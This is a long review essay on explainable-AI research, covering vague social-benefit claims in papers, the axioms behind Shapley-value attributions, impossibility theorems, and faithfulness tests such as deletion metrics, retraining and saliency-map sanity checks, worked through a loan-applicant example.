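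Newer counts measure other things, such as research topics. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, used a classifier on about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 and found that the main research question concerned a societal issue in 12% of them. The figure was 8% for teams made up only of computer scientists and 35% for teams that included social scientists or humanists. The societal emphasis showed no clear trend over the decade. A paper on detecting hate speech can be counted as societal without connecting its detector to anybody's needs.

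Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, come closer to Birhane's question by checking whether authors link what they build to a goal and to the people who would use it. They gave each of 49 highly cited papers on hate speech and related tasks one or more labels for its framing, and 64% of the labels were vague. The most common, at 45%, was for papers that offer a way to detect toxic posts but never specify who would act on the results. Using an automated version of the check on recent papers about fact-checking, they found that vague framings were becoming more common.

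An explanation paper that promises "transparency in lending" without mentioning an applicant, a loan officer or a regulator would be vague in this sense. It is unclear how many papers do this. The survey of 617 explainability papers recorded whether authors demonstrate or discuss a concrete use, but not whether they justify it. None of the newer studies applies Birhane's ratings to recent papers, so there is little basis for saying that the field as a whole has improved or got worse since 2019.

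### Who answers for the promise

Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, argue that machine-learning researchers normally do not have to answer for their social claims, which are statements about a method's social benefits or practical abilities. If a paper claims that its method will help people understand why a bank refused them, and ten years later it has helped no one, most likely nobody will ask the authors about it. Kou's earlier paper, *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024), had already separated social claims from claims about a model's performance, and noted that authors defend performance claims in detail but seldom defend social ones. Kou and colleagues define accountability as requiring a body that can question the authors, judge their answers and impose consequences, and they find no such body for social claims.

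Kou and colleagues think things stay this way because many people believe that a machine-learning scientist's job is to build general models, and that asking for more would restrict free inquiry. They respond with the example of the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, when activists objected to drug trials on uniform groups of patients. This outside pressure widened the science by giving scientists another valid way to run trials, one closer to ordinary clinical practice.

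Kou and colleagues argue that deleting the social claims from papers, as others propose, wouldn't work because the field rewards usefulness and readers and funders would still assume the work is useful. They are most critical of the view that harm is too hard to trace back to a research paper and should be left to the people who deploy systems to worry about, calling it "intellectual laziness".

Research norms also help preserve the gap between the social need and the technical task. Much of machine learning runs on public datasets, common tasks and an agreed way of scoring. Reviewers recognise a higher score on such a task as a result, but not a better-informed loan applicant. Kou and colleagues call this "computational capture", meaning that computational goals push practical ones aside. They add that the funders and large laboratories that set the standards benefit from them.

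The natural reply is that basic research need not prove its uses, because nobody can list in advance everything that a theorem will be good for. NeurIPS takes a similar position in its author checklist, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces. NeurIPS assumes that much of the work will be foundational, with no specific use in view, and asks researchers doing such work to point out harmful uses only where the path to them is direct. The sentence about foundational research still appears in the checklist of *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (November 2026).

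Kou and colleagues respond that even basic research is never neutral about its applications. They cite an analysis of US Department of Defense grant calls by Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, which found that the label "basic research" often obscured military aims. This argument seems too quick, since a funder's motives do not make a theoretical result a promise of practical use. Their evidence of harm is also thin. They set optimistic sentences from face-recognition papers beside the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition error. But they do not show that the police relied on any such paper, and they leave tracing causal links to later work.

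Chamoun and colleagues have a better rule. They classify a paper as clear if it openly states a theoretical aim, even if it identifies no intended users, and as vague if it claims that theoretical findings will "fight hate" without discussing how. Under this rule, authors who study attributions because the mathematics is interesting, and say so, can defend their paper as basic research, but authors who open with a refused applicant cannot. They have used her as part of the argument for publishing the paper, so a reader may fairly ask whether the paper returns to her case.

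### An explanation for what?

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, are stricter about explanation research in particular. They anticipate and reject the defence that science is for science's sake, because the field has no widely accepted definition of explainability. Without one, they argue, only a purpose can connect a technique to the real world. They say researchers who cannot think of any situation where their explanation would help someone should "trash the technique".

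The first misconception they list is that explanation methods need no purpose. They describe the storyline of a typical paper in nearly the same terms as Hancox-Li and Kumar's recipe, but their version ends with the new method winning on a benchmark its authors made up. They ask that a method have at least one purpose, and that its authors show, or at least clearly motivate, how it serves that purpose. MYCIN's explanations would have met this standard because they served first programmers and then doctors.

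Freiesleben and König also reject the belief that one technique, with the right settings, could serve every purpose. Their counterexample is counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "With half the debt, you would have got the loan." The paper that introduced them recommended them for understanding a decision, contesting it, and recourse (finding out how to get a better result). But these purposes conflict. An applicant who wants a loan next year needs an explanation that leaves out age, because she can't become younger, but if she suspects the bank of discriminating against older people, she needs to see age. A designer therefore has to know the applicant's purpose before deciding what the method may return, and the formal problem statement has no place for that information.

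Trust is the first need on Gerlings and colleagues' list, but in their view it is a bad purpose for an explanation. An explanation should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model, and one designed to win their trust could succeed just as well with a bad model. A definite purpose would also make methods easier to compare. Explanation research generally has no ground truth (a set of known correct explanations) to score methods against, but researchers could instead score how well an explanation serves its stated purpose. Not every paper would then need a user study, because what counts as an explanation is partly a conceptual question, and formal tests can be enough once user studies have covered that type of explanation.

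Freiesleben and König deliberately don't name the papers they criticize, and they don't count them. Their claim that "many papers" make the mistake is the impression of two frustrated insiders, but the age example holds however common the mistake is.

### What reviewers reward

Papers keep repeating these faults even though they are well known. The usual explanation is that conferences reward new methods and better scores, and there is good evidence that authors believe this. Of the 100 papers that Birhane and colleagues studied, 96% presented performance as a merit and 77% presented novelty as one. The novelty was mostly technical, and very few authors promoted their paper for applying an existing method to a new area. None of the papers mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons.

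In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) found a similar emphasis at a much larger scale. They used word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. AI subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. Interdisciplinary areas, including human-computer interaction, were less likely than traditional computer science to mention novelty. So the emphasis varies between research communities, and computer scientists can evidently publish without it.

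All of this describes what authors write. Measuring what reviewers reward would require including rejected submissions, or comparing the scores of similar papers with and without a new method, and neither study did this. Kou and colleagues assert that the field limits or even punishes other kinds of work. Their most direct evidence comes from Rubambiza and colleagues, who describe trying to publish research that departed from a purely computational idea of innovation. Reviewers repeatedly rejected it as irrelevant or trivial, and the researchers compromised on how they presented its impact on society. This is one team's experience, in computer networking rather than machine learning.

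Money may also influence which problems researchers choose. The share of papers in Birhane and colleagues' sample with at least one corporate author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. These figures measure authorship and don't establish whether companies steered the choice of problems.

The conferences' written rules are easier to check. NeurIPS began requiring a section on broader impact in 2020, then replaced it with a checklist, as Ashurst, Hine and Sedille (2022) recount in *AI Ethics Statements*. ICML later began to require an impact statement but supplied a stock text for authors with little to say. The stock text, quoted in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), acknowledges many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML warned authors to consider first whether their work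 needed more discussion. In its *Publication Ethics*, ICML also expects them to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods.

These rules call for authors to discuss consequences, with most of the detail about harmful ones. They do not call for evidence that a promised benefit exists. An author could promise that a method will help refused loan applicants and answer every checklist question honestly without ever showing that it had helped one.

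## The method: how axioms decide what an explanation is

Researchers who want to measure each feature's "contribution" to a prediction first have to define it. The best-known definition in feature attribution comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to divide a group's earnings when some members could have earned part of the money without the others.

### Dividing a joint payoff

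Game theorists describe such a group with a set *N* of *n* players and a function *v*. For any subset *S* of the players, *v*(*S*) is the payoff they could get by themselves, and the empty set gets nothing. Shapley's rule lets the players join one at a time and credits each of them with the rise in the payoff when they join. The order affects who gets what, so the rule averages over all possible orders. Player *i* receives

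$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is what player *i* adds to the group *S*. The fraction is the chance that, when players join in a random order, exactly the members of *S* join before *i*.

To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as players. The payoff of a set of features is the model's output when only those features are known, minus its average output. For the woman who was refused a loan, the payoff of all four features together is 60 percentage points, which is her 70% risk minus the average of 10%.

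Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: the shares add up to what the whole group earns. Game theorists call this efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee, who built SHAP on the Shapley value, call it local accuracy.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the same players take part in two games, each player's share of the combined payoff is the sum of their shares in the two.

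The word "additivity" can mean either the first axiom or the last. Hancox-Li and Kumar use it for completeness, because the shares add up to the total, while game theorists use it for linearity, which concerns adding games together.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches why the axioms allow only one result. Any game is a sum of all-or-nothing games, in which a set of players earns a fixed amount if all of them take part and nothing otherwise. In each of these games, the dummy axiom gives players outside the set nothing. Players inside the set are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness give them equal shares. By linearity, each player's share in the original game is the sum of their shares in the all-or-nothing games.

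### Uniqueness as an argument

A uniqueness proof appeals to anyone choosing among dozens of explanation methods. If the axioms are reasonable and only one method satisfies them, the choice seems settled. Lundberg and Lee argued this way for SHAP, requiring local accuracy, no credit for missing features, and consistency. Consistency means that if the model changes and a feature adds no less than before to every group of other features, its share must not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) derives uniqueness from a similar list that also includes a form of symmetry. Hancox-Li and Kumar report that authors often cite uniqueness as a reason to accept a method, and that SHAP's creators hoped their principles would guide future explanation methods.

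The argument works only for someone who wants every axiom on the list. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that dropping any one of symmetry, dummy and linearity allows some other way of dividing the payoff that satisfies the remaining two. Without linearity, for example, a method could split the total equally among all features that affect the prediction. The refused applicant's four features would then get 15 points each, including her income, even though it lowered her estimated risk.

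Nobody would want that explanation, and Kumar and colleagues concede that linearity seems necessary for attributions to be meaningful when the model is itself a sum of separate effects. The case for linearity is weaker for other models. Game theorists had called the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" long before anyone applied it to loans. An applicant who has been refused a loan probably doesn't need the attributions for a sum of two games to equal the sum of the attributions for each game.

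A different list of axioms can single out a different method. *ESENSC* (2026) proposes a rule that takes much less computation than exact Shapley values, which require the payoff of every subset of features (over a million subsets for 20 features). This rule is the only one that satisfies the paper's axioms. With four or more features, SHAP satisfies all of them except information parsimony. But SHAP is also the only method that satisfies its own list of axioms, and we can't use a theorem to choose between the two lists.

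The axioms can also have consequences their supporters may not have intended. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a model predicts more than one output, Shapley's axioms require a separate division for each. If a bank's model predicts both the chance of default and the amount the bank would lose, a method that explains the two jointly has to relax at least one axiom.

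### Did the postcode matter?

Someone who accepts all four axioms must still make another decision before computing anything, and that decision can completely change the answer. The following example adds names and a scale to one from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019).

Suppose a lender's score is 10 times income, where income is 1 if high and 0 if low. The lender also records a postcode indicator, 1 or 0, which the formula ignores. Half of the applicants have high incomes, and the postcode always matches the income because the rich and the poor live in different parts of town. An applicant with a 1 for both scores 10. The average score is 5, so there are 5 points to divide between income and postcode.

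To do so, it needs the model's output when some features are unknown. It can fill in an unknown feature with values drawn from the whole population, independently of the known features, or with values that reflect its correlation with them. In this town, anyone who knows the postcode also knows the income.

| Features known | Score, filling in independently | Score, filling in by correlation |
|---|---|---|
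| None | 5 | 5 |
| Income only | 10 | 10 |
| Postcode only | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The features can join in two orders. With independent replacement, income raises the score from 5 to 10 whether it joins first or second, and the postcode never changes the score, so the attributions are 5 for income and 0 for the postcode. With correlated replacement, whichever feature joins first raises the score by 5 and the other adds nothing, so each feature's average over the two orders is 2.5.

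Both answers add up to 5, and both satisfy all four axioms. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axioms apply to the game, meaning the table above, rather than to the lender's formula. Under the dummy axiom, a player who adds nothing gets nothing. The formula ignores the postcode, but in the right-hand column the postcode still adds something, because it lifts the score from 5 to 10 when nothing else is known. The theorem applies only after somebody has chosen a column, so the axioms do not settle whether an applicant's postcode mattered, which she would want to know if she suspected the lender of discriminating by neighbourhood.

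A second lender might ignore income and set the score at 10 times the postcode, yet every real applicant would get the same score from both lenders. Independent replacement would give the second lender's applicant 0 for income and 5 for the postcode, the reverse of the first lender's result. Correlated replacement would give 2.5 for each input with both lenders. An auditor who wants to know which inputs the formula uses needs independent replacement, while one who thinks lenders that give every real applicant the same score should get the same report would prefer correlated replacement.

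Each option also has a technical drawback. Independent replacement requires scoring a person with a low income and the rich postcode, who does not exist. Hooker and Mentch found the same problem with shuffling, and people can exploit it. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate against real people but show no bias on the artificial records used by a common version of SHAP, so the explanations look fair.

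Correlated replacement avoids such records, but it requires an estimate of how all the features depend on each other, and the result varies with the list of features. If the lender lists only income, income gets all 5 points. If the lender also lists the postcode, each gets 2.5, and adding a third indicator that always matches them would reduce each share to about 1.7. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a duplicate can even change the share of a feature that has no duplicate. They point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore report different numbers.

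### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee's paper defined SHAP with correlated replacement, but used independent replacement as an approximation because correlated replacement is difficult to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues think these attempts made it worse. They believe an explanation should describe what happens when someone changes the program's inputs, regardless of how income and postcode are related in the real world, so they consider independent replacement correct in itself.

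Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), including Lundberg and Lee, argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between independent and correlated replacement depends on the application. Independent replacement is "true to the model" because it credits only features that the model uses, while correlated replacement is "true to the data" because it preserves the relations between features. They supported each choice with an experiment.

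In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. Then they let hypothetical applicants "modify their risk" by setting up to ten of the highest-ranked features to the population average, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent replacement.

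This result was almost inevitable. In a linear model, the independent-replacement value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, *β*(*x* − *μ*). Logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale that Chen and colleagues used, so moving a feature to its average changes the outcome by exactly that amount. They had therefore ranked the features by the same quantity that the test measures. They more or less acknowledge this when they explain the result, but this means the result only illustrates the definition and is not evidence that the explanation helps applicants.

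Hancox-Li and Kumar object to the experiment for a different reason. Most real applicants cannot change one feature and leave the others alone. Someone who takes a second job to raise her income may have to move or borrow for a car. They could not examine the data, which was no longer public, but they expect credit features to be highly correlated. They also dispute the conclusion that being true to the model is best for "most applications of explainable AI". They think this conclusion puts understanding the model ahead of the circumstances in which people use it.

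Although the objection seems right about what the experiment can show applicants, it does not support correlated replacement. People with high incomes tend to live in one part of town, but that does not mean moving there would raise anyone's income. An applicant who wants to know what would happen if she paid off her debts needs causal information, which neither column of the table contains.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, chosen at random, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Correlated replacement found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes the lasso had ignored. The dummy axiom would have been a hindrance here, because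 a biologist would rather test every gene in a related group, whichever ones the model happened to use.

However, an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, was simpler and did about as well with independent replacement. Fitting it took seconds on a laptop, while preparing the correlated Shapley values took six hours.

Correlated replacement might also help an auditor. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Body mass index still received credit because it is correlated with features in the model. A lender might likewise remove race from its model but still use it indirectly through other features, which this kind of attribution could reveal.

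Neither version of SHAP guarantees that a feature given credit is related to the outcome. Suppose the debts on a loan form are inflated in expensive cities, and another column records local prices. A good model would adjust the debt figure by subtracting some of the local price figure. Local prices might have no relation to who defaults, but they make the debt figure more informative. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists both versions of SHAP, along with LIME and Integrated Gradients, among the methods that give suppressors credit. A data scientist may find that useful, but an applicant could easily conclude that the bank considers people in her city unreliable.

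*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the connection between a model and a game "a source of controversy". Chen and colleagues answer that the right connection depends on the purpose of the explanation. This is probably the best answer available, but it means that researchers have to decide on the purpose before they choose a method.

### Three rules, one explanation

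Features that count only in combination also cause difficulty, as correlated features do. Suppose a lender gives an applicant 10 points if she has both a steady job and a clean payment record, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is a person with neither. The job raises the score by 0 if it is added first and by 10 if it is added second, for an average of 5, and the same is true of the record. The explanation therefore assigns 5 points to each, even though she would lose all 10 if she lost either one.

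A second lender gives 5 points for each feature, and a third gives 10 points for having at least one. Applicants to all three lenders get the same explanation.

| Rule | Attributions | Points lost if she loses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points for having both | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| 5 points for each | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| 10 points for having at least one | 5 and 5 | 0 |

The 5 matches what a reader would naturally take it to mean only for the middle rule. Completeness partly explains the mismatch under the first rule, where the two losses add up to 20 points but there are only 10 to divide, so the method has to report something smaller than either loss. The applicant can't learn the relative importance of jobs and payment records from the equal split, because the first rule is an all-or-nothing game, and symmetry prescribes equal shares in such games whatever the features are.

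Sarpong and Commey use the same kind of rule to show the effect of the baseline. If the applicant is compared with somebody who already has a steady job, the job gets 0 and the clean record gets 10. If the rule is written as a product of the two features, Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers as the Shapley value for both baselines. Its formula, which economists call the Aumann–Shapley value and use to share costs, was known before anyone needed to explain neural networks. Neither baseline gives a wrong answer, but an applicant who sees an answer without its baseline could not tell what it means.

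Hancox-Li and Kumar trace the appeal of completeness to linear models with independent features, where each share is the effect of changing one feature. They argue that researchers build complicated models because the world is not like that, so using an axiom to extend this property to those models sacrifices the real interactions for mathematical convenience. They accept that this may be worthwhile for some purposes. Kumar and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that multiplies independent features that all average zero. Every feature gets the same share, whatever its value. If two features have values of 1 and 10, the product is 10 and each gets 5.

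Kumar and colleagues also doubt that Shapley values answer the questions people ask. People usually want to know why they got one result rather than another. A Shapley explanation compares their result with the model's average output, which may not be a possible outcome. In the postcode example, the average score is 5, but everybody scores either 0 or 10, so someone who scored 10 has little reason to ask why they didn't get 5. Shapley values also average over every order in which features can join, and so combine many comparisons of differing relevance, whereas people select the comparison that matters to them.

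### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) that the trouble extends beyond these examples. Their theorem has two main assumptions. First, it assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. Second, it assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class, one whose members can behave in many different ways far from the applicant without changing near her. Neural networks easily meet this second condition.

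An example from Kumar and colleagues helps show why the theorem holds. A model has a single feature *x*, which follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0, across the population. Its score is 2 − (*x* − 1)². A person with *x* = 1 scores 2, and the average score is 0. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires an attribution of 2. The score peaks at *x* = 1, so raising *x* to 1.5 would lower her score to 1.75, even though the large positive attribution might suggest to her that a higher *x* would help further.

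Under a second model, whose score is 2*x*, she again scores 2, the average is again 0, and the attribution is again 2, but at *x* = 1.5 her score would rise to 3. The attribution is the same for both models, so nobody can tell from it which one she faces. Completeness ties the attribution to the gap between her score and the average, which depends on the model's behaviour across the whole population. The model's behaviour near her can therefore vary without changing the attribution.

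Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a statement about any test that uses the attributions to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether a slightly higher income would reduce the applicant's estimated risk. Such a test has one probability of being right when the true answer is yes and another when it is no. In the worst case, the two add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip. Similar results hold for finding spurious features, which a model relies on but should not, and for working out how an applicant could get a different decision.

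The theorem covers only attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linear models are exempt, because they behave the same way near the applicant as everywhere else. The result is also about the worst model in the class, so attributions for a particular trained network may well be better than a coin flip, though the axioms do not guarantee it. The theorem concerns what a person can infer from a method that satisfies completeness and linearity, and SHAP satisfies both without contradiction. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they describe the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

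*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the task concretely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether the woman would have got her loan with half the debt, someone with access to the model can enter half the debt and run the model again. For a clearly specified question, repeated runs like this can do better than many complicated attribution methods.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation reveals about a model in general. They start with all the functions the bank's model could be, given what is known about it. The prediction of 70% rules some out, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of functions than before, where complexity is the set's ability to fit random labels. This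 definition usefully excludes an empty explanation that many other criteria accept. "Your risk is 70% because the model's output is 70%" depends on the model, concerns the right applicant and is perfectly accurate, but it rules out no further functions.

By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the bank discloses only that its model is a decision tree of unlimited size. It becomes informative if the bank also discloses that the tree is shallow. Gradient-based explanations become informative if the function is known to be smooth enough, or if the developer guarantees that the explanation holds for a whole region around the applicant. Günther and colleagues conclude that such explanations in their current form are hard to reconcile with the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act.

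That may be too strict. Their measure gives higher scores to explanations that narrow down the model's behaviour over the whole population, but an applicant could reasonably be satisfied with a reliable fact about her own case. Still, the result fits a pattern. SHAP recovers the true effects in a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, but people can read such a model without SHAP. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, heard von Luxburg, one of Günther's co-authors, give a talk on this pattern at a NeurIPS workshop. She compared the pattern to research on clustering, where guarantees required assumptions so strong that anyone could have seen the clusters by looking at the data.

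*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning they carry overlapping information. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the requirement that shares add up. The order of two collinear features is effectively a coin flip. The paper checks the mathematics with 305 theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language, and recommends averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. If a bank tells an applicant that her debts mattered more than her missed payments, and the two are closely related, the order may depend on which model the bank happened to train.

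### What an axiom can establish

Despite these problems, axioms can prove things that no number of sensible-looking explanations can. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to them because a strange attribution might come from a bad model or a bad method, and the postcode example shows how an axiom can distinguish the two. With independent replacement, a feature that the formula ignores always gets exactly zero. So if an auditor computes the values exactly and the postcode gets 3 points, the method is not at fault. The lender's formula must use the postcode somewhere, even if only for combinations that no real person has.

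A Shapley value of zero does not prove that a feature is irrelevant to a prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions in which a relevant feature has a value of zero, while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. So a lender cannot prove that postcode played no part in a decision by showing that its Shapley value is zero. Completeness is an even weaker safeguard, because the refused applicant's shares of 30, 25, 10 and minus 5 would still add up to 60 if somebody assigned them to the wrong features.

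Sarpong and Commey give further reasons to favour axioms. A theorem about a method holds on every dataset, while a good benchmark result may not. When two methods disagree about an applicant, there is usually no way to settle which is correct, but people can compare the methods' assumptions and decide which they prefer. Sarpong and Commey want every study that reports attributions to state those assumptions, including the baseline and the way of filling in missing features. Much of the criticism of Shapley values depended on such statements. Janzing and colleagues could find the step that gives 2.5 points to a postcode the model ignores because Lundberg and Lee had written that step down.

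Hancox-Li and Kumar's complaint still applies despite this defence, because they object to the step from showing that a method has a property to claiming that the property is desirable. Authors tend to justify that step by calling an axiom intuitive, as if everyone had the same intuitions and the same use for an explanation. Hancox-Li and Kumar suggest that research could start with what users need in a particular setting, rather than with axioms, bringing in users only afterwards to confirm the result.

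The two approaches are compatible if authors state the purpose each axiom serves. The dummy axiom suits an auditor who wants to know which inputs a formula uses, but it hinders a biologist looking for genes. Chen and colleagues chose between axioms this way, although the loan applicants whose purpose they considered were hypothetical.

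## The tests: metrics, datasets and explanations that look right

Researchers who do not want to rely on axioms can test their explanations by experiment, as 56% of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed claim to do. Most of these tests need no human participants. A computer changes the input or the model, and the researchers compare the result with what the explanation led them to expect.

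### Taking features away

The simplest test needs a trained model, one input and an attribution. For the refused loan applicant, it works like this:

1. Rank her features by their attributions: debts (30), missed payments (25), credit history (10), income (minus 5).
2. Replace the first feature with a neutral value, such as the average applicant's, and run the model again.
3. Replace the second feature as well, then the third, until nothing of her own record is left.
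4. Average the model's outputs over these runs.

If the model adds up the four effects, removing the first three features lowers her estimated risk from 70% to 40%, then 15%, then 5%, and removing her income raises it to 10%. The average after the four removals is 17.5%. A method that ranked her features in the opposite order would produce 75%, 65%, 40% and 10%, an average of 47.5%. A lower average is better, because it means the ranking put the features that raised her risk first. Researchers call this average the deletion AUC, short for "area under the curve". The insertion test starts from a neutral record and restores her features one by one, so a higher average is better.

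Someone has to choose what counts as neutral, as with an attribution's baseline. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) stresses that this choice significantly affects the score.

Two other deletion tests suit explanations that only name a few features. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score when the tester removes the named features, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only the named features, and a small fall is good. Suppose an applicant has a steady job and a clean payment record, a lender gives her 10 points, and the explanation is "your steady job". Two of the lending rules from the last section give opposite results:

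| Lender's rule | Points lost without the job | Points lost with only the job |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points for having both | 10 (best possible) | 10 (worst possible) |
| 10 points for having at least one | 0 (worst possible) | 0 (best possible) |

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They also show that either test can conflict with a third, which checks how well the attributions predict changes in the output. The three researchers put eight tests into a common mathematical form and conclude that the conflicts do not come from careless measurement. "Your steady job" could mean that the score depended on the job, which is true under the first rule, or that the job was enough to get the score, which is true under the second.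 Because faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, researchers have to decide what an explanation claims before they can check whether it is faithful.

### Four subsets, two winners

Faithfulness correlation, a test from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. The tester replaces a set of features, adds up their attributions, and records how far the output drops. After doing this for many sets, the tester calculates how closely the sums follow the drops:

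$$\text{faithfulness}=\operatorname*{corr}_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\;\; f(x)-f(x_S)\Big)$$

Here *φᵢ* is the attribution of feature *i*, and *x_S* is the input with the features in *S* replaced. The result is 1 if the sums rise exactly linearly with the drops, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if the sums fall exactly linearly as the drops rise. The 2020 paper samples sets of one fixed size. Hancox-Li and Kumar describe a version that uses all subsets. The income-and-postcode example has only four, so this version is easy to work out by hand.

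In that example, the lender's score is 10 times income, the postcode always matches the income, and the applicant scores 10 against an average of 5. Independent replacement gives attributions of 5 for income and 0 for the postcode, while correlated replacement gives 2.5 for each. The test also has to replace features, and it can use either method.

| Features replaced | Sum of attributions (5 and 0) | Sum of attributions (2.5 and 2.5) | Drop, replacing independently | Drop, replacing by correlation |
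|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Postcode | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last column has a 0 for income because the postcode gives the income away, so the tester puts back the value that was there before. The correlations are:

| How the test replaces features | Attributions 5 and 0 | Attributions 2.5 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.00 | 0.71 |
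| By correlation | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Each attribution method scores best when the test fills in missing features the same way the method does. A researcher who prefers independent replacement will probably use it in the test too, and will then find the preferred method more faithful. Because the test and the method share this choice, researchers can't use the test to judge it.

The 0.82 is also the highest score that any pair of numbers could get with correlated replacement. Removing either feature alone has no effect, but removing both causes a drop of 5, and no pair of separate shares can reproduce that pattern. So a score below 1 doesn't mean that a better attribution exists.

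Hancox-Li and Kumar say that a perfect score implies completeness, but correlation doesn't depend on scale, so attributions of 50 and 0 would also score 1.00 even though they add up to ten times the right total. Some evaluators measure completeness directly, but Sarpong and Commey point out that methods built to satisfy that axiom then "pass trivially".

### Retraining the model, or scrambling it

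The Remove and Retrain (ROAR) test avoids the unrealistic records that replacing features can produce. It deletes the features an explanation marks as important, trains a new model on the remaining features, and measures how much accuracy drops. A large drop is meant to show that the explanation picked the right features.

In the postcode example, retraining without income would make income look unimportant, even though the lender's formula uses only income, because the new model would learn to use the postcode and would lose no accuracy. Breiman's two correlated hepatitis variables had the same problem. The retrained model is also a different model from the one that scored the applicant. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object on practical grounds that people often need explanations where they have no access to the underlying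 model.

A saliency map is a feature attribution for a picture, drawn as an image that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made these maps for a trained network, then replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and made the maps again. Randomizing the weights erases everything the network learned, so the new maps should look very different.

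The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In its maps of a bird, the outline stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions stayed similar. But positive and negative attributions got mixed up, and once the ranking took signs into account, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost immediately. The outline stayed visible because Integrated Gradients multiplies each averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the bird's shape shows through regardless of what the network has learned.

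In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks do no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as if it were evidence for the answer. The researchers also thought an analyst could mistake the Integrated Gradients maps for legitimate ones.

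According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the methods that failed these tests had done very well on other metrics. But passing proves little, since an explanation can change when the model changes and still be wrong. Failing is not always conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the pictures and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained more than one object and only one of them determined the label.

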